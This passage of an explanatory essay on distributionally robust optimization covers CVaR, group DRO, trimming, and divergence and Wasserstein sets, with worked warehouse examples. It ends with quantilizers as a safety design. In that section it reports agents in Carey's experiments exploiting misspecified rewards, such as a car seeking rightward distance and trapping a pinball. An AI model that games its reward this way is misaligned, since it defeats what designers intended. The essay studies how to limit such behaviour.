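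This is weaker evidence than a live trial, because the researchers assigned the dialects the workers typed in and simulated the later rounds from the survey answers. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, so some of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what people wanted. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions on loans, admissions or criminal justice, because the examples with the highest losses may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

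### Why a worst-case objective can select the same classifier

Suppose a second program misjudges 8% of the photographs both inland and on the coast, where the first program misjudges 20%. Yet the second program's worst-case error rate over a chi-square ball of radius 9 is 89%, against 80% for the first. An owner who minimizes the worst case therefore keeps the first program, as she would if she compared average error rates.

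Hu and colleagues prove that this always happens when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The adversary does best by raising the probability of every error by the same factor, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the average error rate and rises with it until the worst case reaches 100%. Choosing between finished classifiers by their worst-case error rate over a φ-divergence ball is therefore the same as choosing by their average error rate. If the owner instead takes the worst case over mixtures of the inland and coastal groups, the first program has a worst-case error rate of 20% and the second 8%, so she picks the second.

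Because the error rate changes in jumps, training algorithms minimize a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues further show that if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, some minimizer of the worst-case substitute loss makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For realistic models with a single numerical output, they show that any solution where worst-case training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss, which increases faster on badly fitted examples. In classification, training with the steeper loss usually still optimizes for the training distribution, and it gives more influence to mislabelled examples.

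Worst-case training can still be useful despite the second result, because a limited model has to compromise between examples and a steeper loss can change the compromise. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that the bound can be loose for error rates, but reply that it is still a valid upper bound and is nearly exact in examples such as the two groups above. If the training loss is also the loss people care about, as with squared error in regression, a steeper loss may make the model more robust, provided the data contain no outliers.

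Hu and colleagues compared average-loss training on eight classification datasets with two worst-case methods, one that reweighted single examples and one that reweighted whole classes. They used linear models and a KL radius of 0.5, and measured both the ordinary error and the error under the worst change in class proportions within that radius. Reweighting single examples raised the ordinary error on all eight datasets and lowered the error under changed proportions on only two. Reweighting classes lowered the error under changed proportions on seven. On a letter-recognition dataset, that error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Because training and testing used the same classes and the same radius, the experiment shows that the method handles a change the user has specified correctly in advance.

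### Named groups and zero training loss

The worst case over all mixtures of named groups is the highest average loss of any one group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) calls the method that minimizes this loss group DRO and tests it on large neural networks. The training data must label each example's group, but the trained model does not need the labels.

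They chose three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. In Waterbirds, the model must tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds appear in front of water. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it must recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". Each group is a combination of an answer and the irrelevant feature, and the smallest group in Waterbirds is water birds on land.

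At first, group DRO hardly helped. Networks with enough parameters can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and under any reweighting of the groups. A model that minimizes the average loss therefore also nearly minimizes the worst-case loss. On CelebA, average-loss training and group DRO both reached almost 100% training accuracy in every group, but only 41.1% accuracy on new photographs from the worst group.

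The remedy was strong regularization, which prevents the network from fitting the sample exactly. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or increased the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The model then had to make errors on some training examples. Average-loss training concentrated these errors in the small groups, while group DRO spread them across groups. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7% for group DRO and fell to 37.8% for average-loss training.

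The last comparison favours group DRO, because a setting that suits one method may not suit the other. In a fairer test, the researchers tuned each method separately and added a common alternative, upweighting, which samples all groups equally often. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of smallest group in training | 56 of 4,795 | 1,387 of 162,770 | 1,521 of 206,175 |
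| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, tuned | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Upweighting, tuned | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO, tuned | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

After tuning, group DRO was 1.4 to 3.5 points less accurate overall than average-loss training. On the two image tasks, simple upweighting achieved most of the same gain in worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, upweighting did worse than average-loss training because the groups differ in difficulty as well as size. Under standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, an exception to the paper's statement that it brings no improvement in those settings.

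When the groups are known, the set of mixtures allows for a changed population but not for sampling error within each group. The average loss on 56 training photographs of water birds on land is a poor estimate of the loss on new ones. To allow for this error, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√m to each group's training loss, where m is the group's size and C is a constant that they chose on separate validation data. With the strong penalty on parameters, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, and on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%.

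Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) later proved a theorem that explains why reweighting alone achieves so little. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is average-loss training) covers every method that gives the examples weights, possibly changing them at each step, and minimizes the weighted loss. These methods include upweighting, CVaR, chi-square balls and group DRO.

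In a linear model with squared loss, each training step adds to the parameters some multiple of each example's input. The weights change the multiples, but the total change in the parameters is always a linear combination of the n inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all n examples. Training that starts from the same values and brings the loss to zero therefore ends at the same parameters, whatever the weights. For example, with a single input (1, 1) and correct output 2, training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) whether the example has weight 1 or 20, although (2, 0) fits it equally well.

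They extend the result to very wide neural networks, where the difference between the final models approaches zero as the width grows. This version assumes that every example's weight settles at a positive value, which CVaR may violate because its worst case gives well-fitted examples weight zero. They also prove that regularization makes little difference unless it is strong enough to lower training accuracy considerably, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The theorem describes endless training of very wide networks, so it doesn't rule out the exception on Waterbirds, where a network of ordinary size was trained for a finite time.

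### Mislabelled examples

When the training loss does not reach zero, worst-case training concentrates on the examples with the highest losses. Some of these belong to neglected groups, and others are mislabelled. If a fraction ε of the sample is mislabelled, those examples can make up as much as ε/α of the tail that CVaR averages. With 1% of the sample mislabelled, they can fill a tenth of the tail when α = 0.1 and all of it when α = 0.01.

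*DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimization; Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. On 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-square worst-case training were less accurate than average-loss training and fluctuated widely during training. The researchers then removed the 200 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, retrained it, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining 4,049, the worst-case methods became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels then hurt average-loss training slightly and the worst-case methods badly.

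The removal test alone would not establish the cause, because the highest-loss examples it deletes might be genuine members of a hard group, and deleting even genuine examples brings the worst case closer to the average. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

Their remedy is to drop the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses at each step and apply the worst-case loss to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which the task is to spot toxic ones. The methods did not use group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

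| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| CVaR, trimmed | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square, trimmed | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Without trimming, the worst-case methods clearly beat average-loss training on worst-group accuracy only on CelebA, and there CVaR reduced overall accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in every case, but on COMPAS the trimmed methods beat average-loss training by less than one percentage point, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals overlap.

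These figures still depend on group labels. Accuracy varied so much during training that the results depended heavily on when training stopped. Zhai and colleagues chose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the groups there. They tried several ways to choose without group labels, including taking the version with the lowest CVaR, and found none satisfactory. The main attraction of CVaR over group DRO is that it works without named groups, but the procedure as a whole still needed them.

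The best α in the experiments also departed from the theory of the radius. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the examples, so the guarantee requires α = 0.008, but plain CVaR performed best at α = 0.1. The researchers conjecture that about 0.5% of the examples are noise. If so, noise could fill more than 60% of the tail at α = 0.008, but only 5% at α = 0.1. However, training at α = 0.1 does not guarantee a bound for a group of 0.8%.

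Trimming has its own guarantee, but it is weak. If the root-mean-square loss on clean data is at most σ, then for α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the theorem in *DORO* bounds the worst group's average loss by 3 times the trimmed CVaR or about 3.0σ, whichever is larger. The assumption on σ alone implies a bound of σ/√0.1, or about 3.2σ. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), DORO's training algorithm also lacks a proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) builds the same kind of filter into a Bayesian version of worst-case optimization and analyses its convergence as the sample grows.

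Trimming also gives up the duality this protection depends on. It puts weight 0 on the worst ranks and positive weight on the next-worst ones. In a coherent law-invariant measure with a single weighting, the weight can never be lower on a worse rank, so trimmed CVaR is not a worst-case expectation over any ambiguity set. For the warehouse, trimming 1% of the probability removes the collapse, and CVaR at 0.05 falls from 28 to 10. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this conflict in 2018, observing that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can look just like a minority group. The owner cannot tell from the size of a loss whether the record of a collapse is a clerical error, so she needs other evidence, such as an inspection report.

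## Outcomes to which the model gives no probability: Wasserstein and related sets

The owner can drop the record of a collapse from her data or count it twenty times, but neither adds an event missing from her records. Every ambiguity set defined by likelihood ratios has this limit, because any multiple of 0 is 0. Each distribution Q in such a set is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event that is impossible under P is also impossible under Q.

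Suppose the warehouse model lists the explosion next door as a fourth outcome, with cost 1,000 and nominal probability 0. The worst-case expected costs at α = 0.05 stay at 28 for CVaR, 46.6 for the chi-square ball and 77.0 for the KL ball. If the true probability of an explosion is 0.05, only the KL figure exceeds the true expected cost of 51.8, and only because the KL worst case overstates the chance of a collapse. If the owner buys a policy that covers everything except explosions, her remaining cost has a true mean of 50, but all three sets give it a risk of 0.

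### Divergences with a finite growth rate

Some divergences do let probability move to new outcomes. Suppose a new outcome has a tiny nominal probability p, and Q gives it probability q. The outcome contributes p × φ(q/p) to the divergence, which equals q × φ(s)/s with s = q/p. As p shrinks to 0, s grows without limit, and the contribution approaches q times the limit of φ(s)/s, the growth rate of φ. If the growth rate is infinite, any probability on a new outcome makes the divergence infinite. If it is finite, the adversary can put probability there, and each unit adds a fixed amount to the divergence.

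Kuhn and colleagues define φ-divergences in this extended way. Their list includes the likelihood divergence, which is KL with P and Q swapped. The table uses a radius of 0.05 for the four-outcome model.

| Divergence | Growth rate | Highest probability of an explosion | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | infinite | 0 | 6.4 |
| Chi-square | infinite | 0 | 4.2 |
| Total variation | 1/2 | 0.05 | 51.9 |
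| Likelihood | 1 | 0.049 | 50.6 |

Many papers restrict the ball to distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to P. The restriction changes nothing for KL and chi-square, but for total variation it lowers the worst case from 51.9 to 6.9. Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature on total variation uses the restricted ball.

The duals of the two balls differ in one condition. In the reserve formula for a divergence ball, with reserve η and multiplier λ, the unrestricted version also requires

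η + λ × growth rate ≥ the largest cost in any outcome that the planner considers possible

Each unit of probability on a new outcome adds that outcome's cost minus η to the adversary's total and subtracts λ times the growth rate. The net amount must not be positive for any outcome, or the adversary could increase his total without limit. In the restricted version, this condition applies only to outcomes that are possible under P, and the formula satisfies it automatically.

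The likelihood ball suits an owner who works from records. If there are finitely many outcomes, the ball of radius r around the observed frequencies of n records contains the distributions that make those records at least e^(−nr) times as likely as the frequencies do. Suppose she has 100 years of records without an explosion and keeps every distribution that makes them at least 0.05 times as likely. She must then allow for a yearly explosion probability of up to about 0.03, which adds almost 30 to her expected cost.

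All these divergences treat every new outcome as equally far from the model. Suppose the price of a roof repair rises from 10 to 11. The total variation distance from P is then 0.09, the same as if an explosion occurred in place of every damaged roof, and the KL divergence is infinite in both cases. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a similar example with images that an attacker has altered to mislead a classifier. They look almost the same as the originals, but none is in the training distribution.

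### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart outcomes are. We can think of P as a pile of sand, with the height at each outcome equal to its probability, and of Q as another pile that we want to build from the same sand. A transport plan is a choice of how much sand to move from each place to each other place. For each plan, we multiply the amount of sand in each move by the distance it travels and add up the results. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest total that any plan achieves.

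If the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their costs, raising the price of a roof repair from 10 to 11 has a transport cost of 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. Replacing every damaged roof with an explosion has a transport cost of 0.09 × 990 = 89.1.

Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, compare two artificial patient populations with an original one. Both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original, but their Wasserstein distances from it, computed with squared differences in a risk index, are 2.07 and 1.42. The population at 2.07 has fewer high-risk patients than the original, so a larger Wasserstein distance does not mean a more harmful change.

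Total variation is also a transport cost, in which any move, however short, has cost 1. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines the two ideas, and its ball of radius r contains every distribution that the adversary can reach by moving at most r of the probability anywhere and the rest by a distance of at most r.

### The dual in one dimension

Let each outcome be a number z, let |z′ − z| be the distance between z and z′, and let X(z) be the cost in outcome z. The adversary chooses where to move the probability at each z, and the average distance moved may be at most r. For any price λ ≥ 0 per unit of distance, his expected cost E_Q[X] is at most

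λr + (average over his plan of X(z′) − λ|z′ − z|)

because the average distance is at most r. The average in brackets cannot exceed what he would get by sending each z to its best destination. This gives one half of the duality:

max over Q of E_Q[X] = min over λ ≥ 0 of ( λr + E_P[ max over z′ of (X(z′) − λ|z′ − z|) ] )

The other half follows the argument for divergence balls. If V(r) is the worst-case expected cost and λ is the slope of the line that touches its graph at r, then any plan with average distance D has expected cost at most V(r) + λ(D − r). Applying this to the plan that sends each z to its best destination shows that the right side is at most V(r). Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for general distances if r is positive and the cost takes the higher value wherever it jumps.

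The inner maximum covers every z′ that the planner considers possible, so an explosion can count even if its nominal probability is 0.

Now suppose the cost has slope at most 1, meaning that X(z′) and X(z) never differ by more than |z′ − z|. At λ = 1, no move gains more than it costs, so the inner maximum is X(z) and the worst case is at most E_P[X] + r. If the outcome is the damage itself, so that X(z) = z, every upward move raises the mean by exactly the distance moved. The worst case is then the mean plus the radius:

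1.9 + r

This holds until all the probability is on the largest possible damage. For a cost with slope at most K, the bound is the mean plus Kr.

The set can change a decision only if the options have different slopes, because adding r to every option would not change which is best. Suppose an insurer offers to cover any share of the damage for a premium of 5 times that share. If the owner keeps a share s, her cost has slope s, and its worst-case expectation is s(1.9 + r) + 5(1 − s). She insures everything if r is above 3.1 and nothing if it is below.

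### Penalties on large coefficients

Suppose the owner predicts storm damage from the readings of two wind gauges. The gauges always agree in her records, so a rule that weights them 0.5 and 0.5 makes the same predictions on every record as a rule that weights them 3 and −2. Since the two rules have identical errors, they have the same worst-case error over any set defined by likelihood ratios. But if one gauge later reads 1 too high, the first rule's prediction changes by 0.5 and the second's by 2 or 3, depending on the gauge.

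A Wasserstein set distinguishes the two rules. Let the adversary move the pair of readings by a distance t, measured in the ordinary way in the plane, while the true damage stays the same. The prediction then changes by at most t times the length of the weight vector w, and some direction achieves this. If the loss is the absolute error, the worst case over a ball of radius r is

average error on the records + r × √(w₁² + w₂²)

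The lengths are 0.71 and 3.61, so at r = 0.1 the worst case adds 0.07 for the first rule and 0.36 for the second. Statisticians call this added term norm regularization and have long used it to keep models from fitting a sample too closely. The penalty depends on the choice of distance. If the distance is the largest change in any one reading, the penalty is r times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for the first rule and 5 for the second.

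The same formula applies to classifiers trained with the logistic loss if the adversary can change the inputs but not the labels. The slope of that loss in the classifier's score is always below 1 but approaches 1 for badly misclassified examples. The adversary therefore gets closest to the bound by moving a tiny fraction of the data extremely far. Kuhn and colleagues report that such formulas are exact for many linear prediction models.

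For squared error, the worst case over this kind of ball is infinite if inputs can be arbitrarily large, because the slope of squared error has no limit. Researchers often use the 2-Wasserstein distance instead, which is the square root of the lowest average squared distance. If only the inputs can move, the worst-case root-mean-square error equals the root-mean-square error on the records plus r times the length of w.

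A penalty also appears when the planner both dislikes spread and doubts the model. The reserve formula for CVaR at level α weights each unit of overrun by 1/α, so for a cost with slope 1, the worst-case CVaR within radius r is at most CVaR + r/α. The adversary reaches this bound by adding r/α to each outcome in the tail. For the storm damage at α = 0.05, a radius of 0.1 raises the worst-case CVaR from 28 to 30.

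Nguyen and colleagues report a similar result for portfolios under any convex distortion risk measure, where the worst case is the nominal risk plus a penalty on the norm of the portfolio weights. If the penalty is the length of the weight vector, it is 0.71 for an equal split between two assets and 1 for putting everything in one. Kuhn and colleagues add that, as the radius grows without limit, the best portfolio splits the money equally among all assets, a rule that many investors follow.

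### Where the outcomes lie

The worst-case mean over a Wasserstein ball of radius r around P is a coherent risk measure, like the worst-case mean over any fixed set of distributions. If there are finitely many outcomes, the ball is closed and convex, so it is the risk envelope of that measure. If the true distribution is in the ball, the worst-case mean is at least the true expected cost of every decision.

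Unlike the divergence measures, this one is usually not law-invariant. Suppose a river reaches 2 metres in most years and 3 metres with probability 0.01. One warehouse has a flood wall of 2.1 metres and another has one of 2.9 metres, and each loses 100 if the water reaches the top of its wall. Both losses have probability 0.01 under P, so every divergence ball gives them the same risk.

Now suppose the adversary can move the water level by 0.01 metres on average. To flood the first warehouse, he has to raise the water by 0.1 metres, so he can add 0.01/0.1 = 0.10 to its probability of flooding. That probability becomes 0.11, and the worst-case loss is 11. To flood the second warehouse, he has to raise the water by 0.9 metres, so he can add only about 0.011, and the worst-case loss is about 2.1.

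The measure is law-invariant when the distance between outcomes is the difference in cost, as in the formula 1.9 + r. With other distances, the planner can express doubt about one part of the model. The two leak sensors, for example, each miss a burst with nominal probability 0.01. Suppose the distance between "works" and "fails" is 1 for the untested sensor and 10 for the tested one. With radius 0.09, the worst-case probability of a miss is then 0.10 for the untested sensor and 0.019 for the tested one, so an owner who faces a loss of 100 would pay up to about 8 more for the tested one.

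### Distance, support and radius

To use a Wasserstein set, the planner has to supply a distance between outcomes, a support (the outcomes she considers possible) and a radius.

The choice of support can determine whether the owner buys insurance. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs 5 and pays for damage up to 100 a year. The owner compares worst-case expected costs at a radius of 50, which is just large enough to include the distribution with a 0.05 chance of an explosion.

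| Possible damage | No insurance | Policy that pays up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 or 100 | 51.9 | 5 |
| 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| Any amount | 51.9 | 55 |

In the first row, the policy covers every outcome on her list. In the second, the adversary moves all the collapses and some of the damaged roofs to the explosion, where the owner still pays 900. In the third, he can move the collapses even further, and the policy is worse than no policy. She can get the third answer without having thought of the chemical store, but only if she has allowed for damage of any size. However, a support that is too large admits implausible distributions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a Wasserstein ball may contain "unrealistic pathological distributions" because it doesn't account for structural knowledge, such as symmetry.

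The distance has to match the kind of error that the planner fears. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) argues that the Wasserstein distance captures geometric perturbations but not changes in class proportions or transition probabilities. In the aerial photograph example, suppose a typical inland photograph is at distance 100 from a typical coastal one. If the mix changes from one tenth coastal to all coastal, nine tenths of the probability moves by 100, so the set needs a radius of 90 to include the change. With that radius, the adversary could instead alter every photograph by 90, almost enough to turn an inland scene into a coastal one. CVaR at 0.1 covers the same change in the mix without allowing any altered photographs.

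Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, point out that a ball whose radius is too small may leave out the true distribution, while one whose radius is too large gives an extremely loose bound. They propose minimizing β times the worst case plus 1 − β times the sample average. For the storm damage this gives 1.9 + βr, the same as a smaller ball of radius βr, so the planner still has to decide how cautious to be.

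*Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein* (2017) points out that a Wasserstein ball around a sample, unlike a KL ball, can contain a continuous distribution. More data reduces sampling error, but slowly in high dimensions. When d is above 2, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and its population typically shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data. Nguyen and colleagues note that some guarantees avoid this problem, but that they depend on how complex the family of possible decisions is.

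### Comparing the sets under a shift

Classifiers trained against a Wasserstein set should do best when the test data shift in the ways the set allows. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) compares such classifiers with others trained on the average loss or on a chi-square worst case. Both worst-case methods beat average-loss training under both Wasserstein perturbations and chi-square reweightings. Wasserstein training did much better than chi-square training under large Wasserstein perturbations.

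Shen and colleagues compared KL and Wasserstein sets on the International Stroke Trial, which has records of 19,435 patients. They considered two options, giving both aspirin and heparin or giving neither, and based the cost on events within 14 days, such as a second stroke or death. To create a shift, they removed from the training set a random half of the patients who were not fully conscious. They then computed the worst-case cost of choosing the treatment at random and of a policy trained to minimize the worst case.

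| Set | Radius | Random choice | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.374 | 0.368 |
| KL | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

The Wasserstein rows come from a smoothed approximation. A linear program that used only part of the support gave lower values for the random choice (0.53, 0.61 and 0.79). The radii of the two kinds of set are in different units, so the higher Wasserstein values do not show that Wasserstein sets protect better.

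The shift also favours KL. If a share u of all patients are not fully conscious, removing half of them from the training set makes them 2 − u times as common in the test set as in the training set. The likelihood ratio stays below 2, and the KL divergence is at most about 0.06 for any u. Apart from sampling error, the KL ball of radius 0.1, whose worst-case cost is 0.374, therefore contains the test population. The experiment changes how often each kind of patient appears but adds no new kind, so it does not test the main advantage of a Wasserstein set.

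Shen and colleagues also argue that a Wasserstein radius is easier to estimate. One can split the training data in two and measure the distance between the halves, whereas the KL divergence is infinite if one half contains a kind of patient that the other lacks. But both halves of their training set have the same shortage of patients who are not fully conscious. The distance between the halves measures sampling error, and it would be about the same if the researchers had not removed any of these patients.

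## Quantilizers: the same cap on likelihood ratios, applied by the agent

So far, a likelihood ratio has described an error in a model, and the planner has had to guess how large that error might be. An agent that picks its actions at random also has likelihood ratios, between its own probabilities for the actions and those of a reference distribution, and it can keep these ratios below any cap it chooses. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this fact in 2015 to design the quantilizer, an agent for tasks whose stated goal leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

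### A random choice among the best plans

A quantilizer needs an estimated utility U for each action and a base distribution γ over actions that people trust, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A maximizer takes the action with the highest U, however unusual it is. A quantilizer with fraction q ranks the actions by U, keeps the best ones with total base probability q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If an action lies across the boundary, only the part of its probability that fits counts, just as only some of the damaged roofs counted towards the worst 5% of storm damage. With q = 1, the agent samples from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions with positive base probability.

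Suppose the warehouse owner has a program that chooses among 1,000 plans for cutting her running costs. Her former manager would have been equally likely to pick any of them, and their estimated benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. One plan switches off the fire alarm, which has an expected cost of 100 that the estimates leave out. The manager's expected hidden cost is therefore 100/1,000 = 0.1. If a maximizer picks that plan, the expected hidden cost is 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 picks at random among the 50 plans with the highest estimates, so even if the dangerous plan is one of them, the expected hidden cost is 100/50 = 2.

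To bound the cost in general, let π(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. This is γ(a)/q for actions inside the top fraction, less for an action on the boundary, and 0 for the rest. So π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and for any hidden cost c that is never negative,

E_π[c] = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = E_γ[c] / q

At q = 0.05, the expected hidden cost is therefore at most 20 times that of the base distribution, and the example reaches this limit. The bound doesn't depend on U, so it holds even if the estimates are worthless or rank the most harmful plans first.

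The program can draw N proposals from the base distribution and pick at random among the best m, so it does not need a list of all possible actions. Each proposal has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so the program takes action a with probability at most Nγ(a)/m, which is the same cap with q = m/N. Taking the best of 20 proposals satisfies the bound for q = 0.05, but the average estimated benefit is then about 9.5 instead of the quantilizer's 9.75.

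### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies that satisfy this bound for every non-negative cost. If π is such a policy, applying the bound to a cost that is 1 for one action a and 0 for all others gives π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. This holds for every action, so no likelihood ratio π(a)/γ(a) can exceed 1/q. As with CVaR's adversary, the best policy under this cap gives the highest-utility actions their full allowance of γ(a)/q first, which is what the quantilizer does.

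Any rule that always picks the same action fails the test if that action is rare under the base. In the 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey points out that this applies to agents that add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to their estimated utility and then take the action with the highest total. If 1,000 plans are equally likely under the base, always picking one makes it 1,000 times as likely, and the whole hidden cost may be in that plan.

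### The agent as the adversary

The proof solves the same linear program as CVaR. The policies that keep every ratio at or below 1/q are exactly the distributions in the risk envelope of CVaR at tail fraction α = q, with γ as the nominal distribution. In CVaR, an imaginary adversary picks the member of that set with the highest expected cost. The quantilizer picks the member with the highest expected utility, which is the average of U over the best q of the base distribution. Because its policy is in the envelope, its expected hidden cost is at most the CVaR of that cost, so

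E_π[c] ≤ CVaR_q(c) ≤ E_γ[c] / q

The second inequality is the reserve formula with a reserve of 0. Both inequalities are equalities for the fire alarm, but the bound exceeds the CVaR when many plans have hidden costs. If every plan also disturbs the neighbours at a cost of 1, the base's expected hidden cost is 1.1 and the bound is 22, but the CVaR is only 3, because a cost that every plan shares stays at 1 under any reweighting.

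A quantilizer's cap holds by construction because the agent controls the probabilities of its own actions, whereas a planner can only guess whether the cap holds for her model. A quantilizer also never takes actions that have probability 0 under the base distribution, so those actions pose no danger. CVaR, by contrast, ignores events that have probability 0 under the model, even though they may still happen.

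What people have to supply is a figure k for the expected hidden cost of the base. Suppose a policy's largest likelihood ratio is 1/q. An adversary who can place hidden costs anywhere, as long as they average at most k under the base, puts them all on the action with that ratio, and the policy's expected hidden cost is k/q. The highest net benefit that any policy with this ratio can guarantee is therefore

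(average of U over the best q of the base) − k/q

For the owner's plans with k = 0.1, this is 10 − 5q − 0.1/q.

| q | Expected benefit | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the manager) | 5.00 | 0.1 | 4.90 |
| 0.5 | 7.50 | 0.2 | 7.30 |
| 0.14 | 9.30 | 0.7 | 8.59 |
| 0.05 | 9.75 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 (one plan) | 10.00 | 100 | −90.0 |

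The guarantee is highest at q ≈ 0.14. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the worse half of the plans, while the possible harm keeps growing as q shrinks.

The cap also limits how often a quantilizer can choose plans that are rare under the base distribution. If an excellent plan has a base probability of one in a billion, an agent that takes it half the time needs a q of at most two in a billion, and the bound then allows an expected hidden cost at least 500 million times the base's. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where choosing well among ordinary actions is enough.

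### A base that is not safe

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the method as appealing because it defines a safe class of actions without requiring trust in any single action, and then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If ten of the owner's 1,000 plans had a hidden cost of 100, k would be 1. The best q would then be 0.45, with a guaranteed net benefit of only 5.5. If k is 5 or more, the best q is 1, and the owner should copy the manager.

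People who serve as the base may also change their behaviour once they know the rule. Suppose a school hires at random from the 5% of applicants whose former pupils had the highest test scores. If one applicant in a thousand faked the scores, the school hires a cheat at most 2% of the time. But if applicants learn the rule and a tenth of them start to cheat, cheats can fill the whole top 5%. *Embedded Agency* calls such manipulation by other agents adversarial Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

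Hidden benefits are a less obvious problem. The proof requires c to be non-negative, so it covers harm that the estimates omit but not good. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) derives the guarantee when each action may also have a hidden benefit of up to b. The guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1)b, or 19b at q = 0.05.

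The owner's plans show why. Suppose 950 of them have a hidden benefit of 1, perhaps because they keep staff who know the building, and the other 50 each have a hidden cost of 21. The manager's average hidden effect is 0.95 − 1.05 = −0.1, the same as in the original example. If the 50 costly plans also have the highest estimates, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 always picks one of them, for a net benefit of 9.75 − 21 = −11.25.

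Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the base has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but do at most a fixed amount of harm, either the maximizer or the copy has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. The adversary can then place all the hidden benefits on actions that the quantilizer never takes, so the quantilizer loses as much as a maximizer would and gains less utility.

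Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differs from what the designer wants. In one, a car should cross a finish line on a hill but gets reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged hopping robot gets reward for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. To build each quantilizer, he ranked recordings of human play by the agent's reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction. Agents that maximized this reward exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the designer's measure.

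Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but larger values of q hardly helped, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the car and pinball tasks. Pinball is the only one of the three where the theory gives a guarantee, because the hidden effect there can only do harm. The networks learned from a limited number of recordings, 380 for pinball, so they only approximated a quantilizer. The paper also reports results for q = 0.01 even though its description of the method gives 0.125 as the smallest q.

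### Repeated choices

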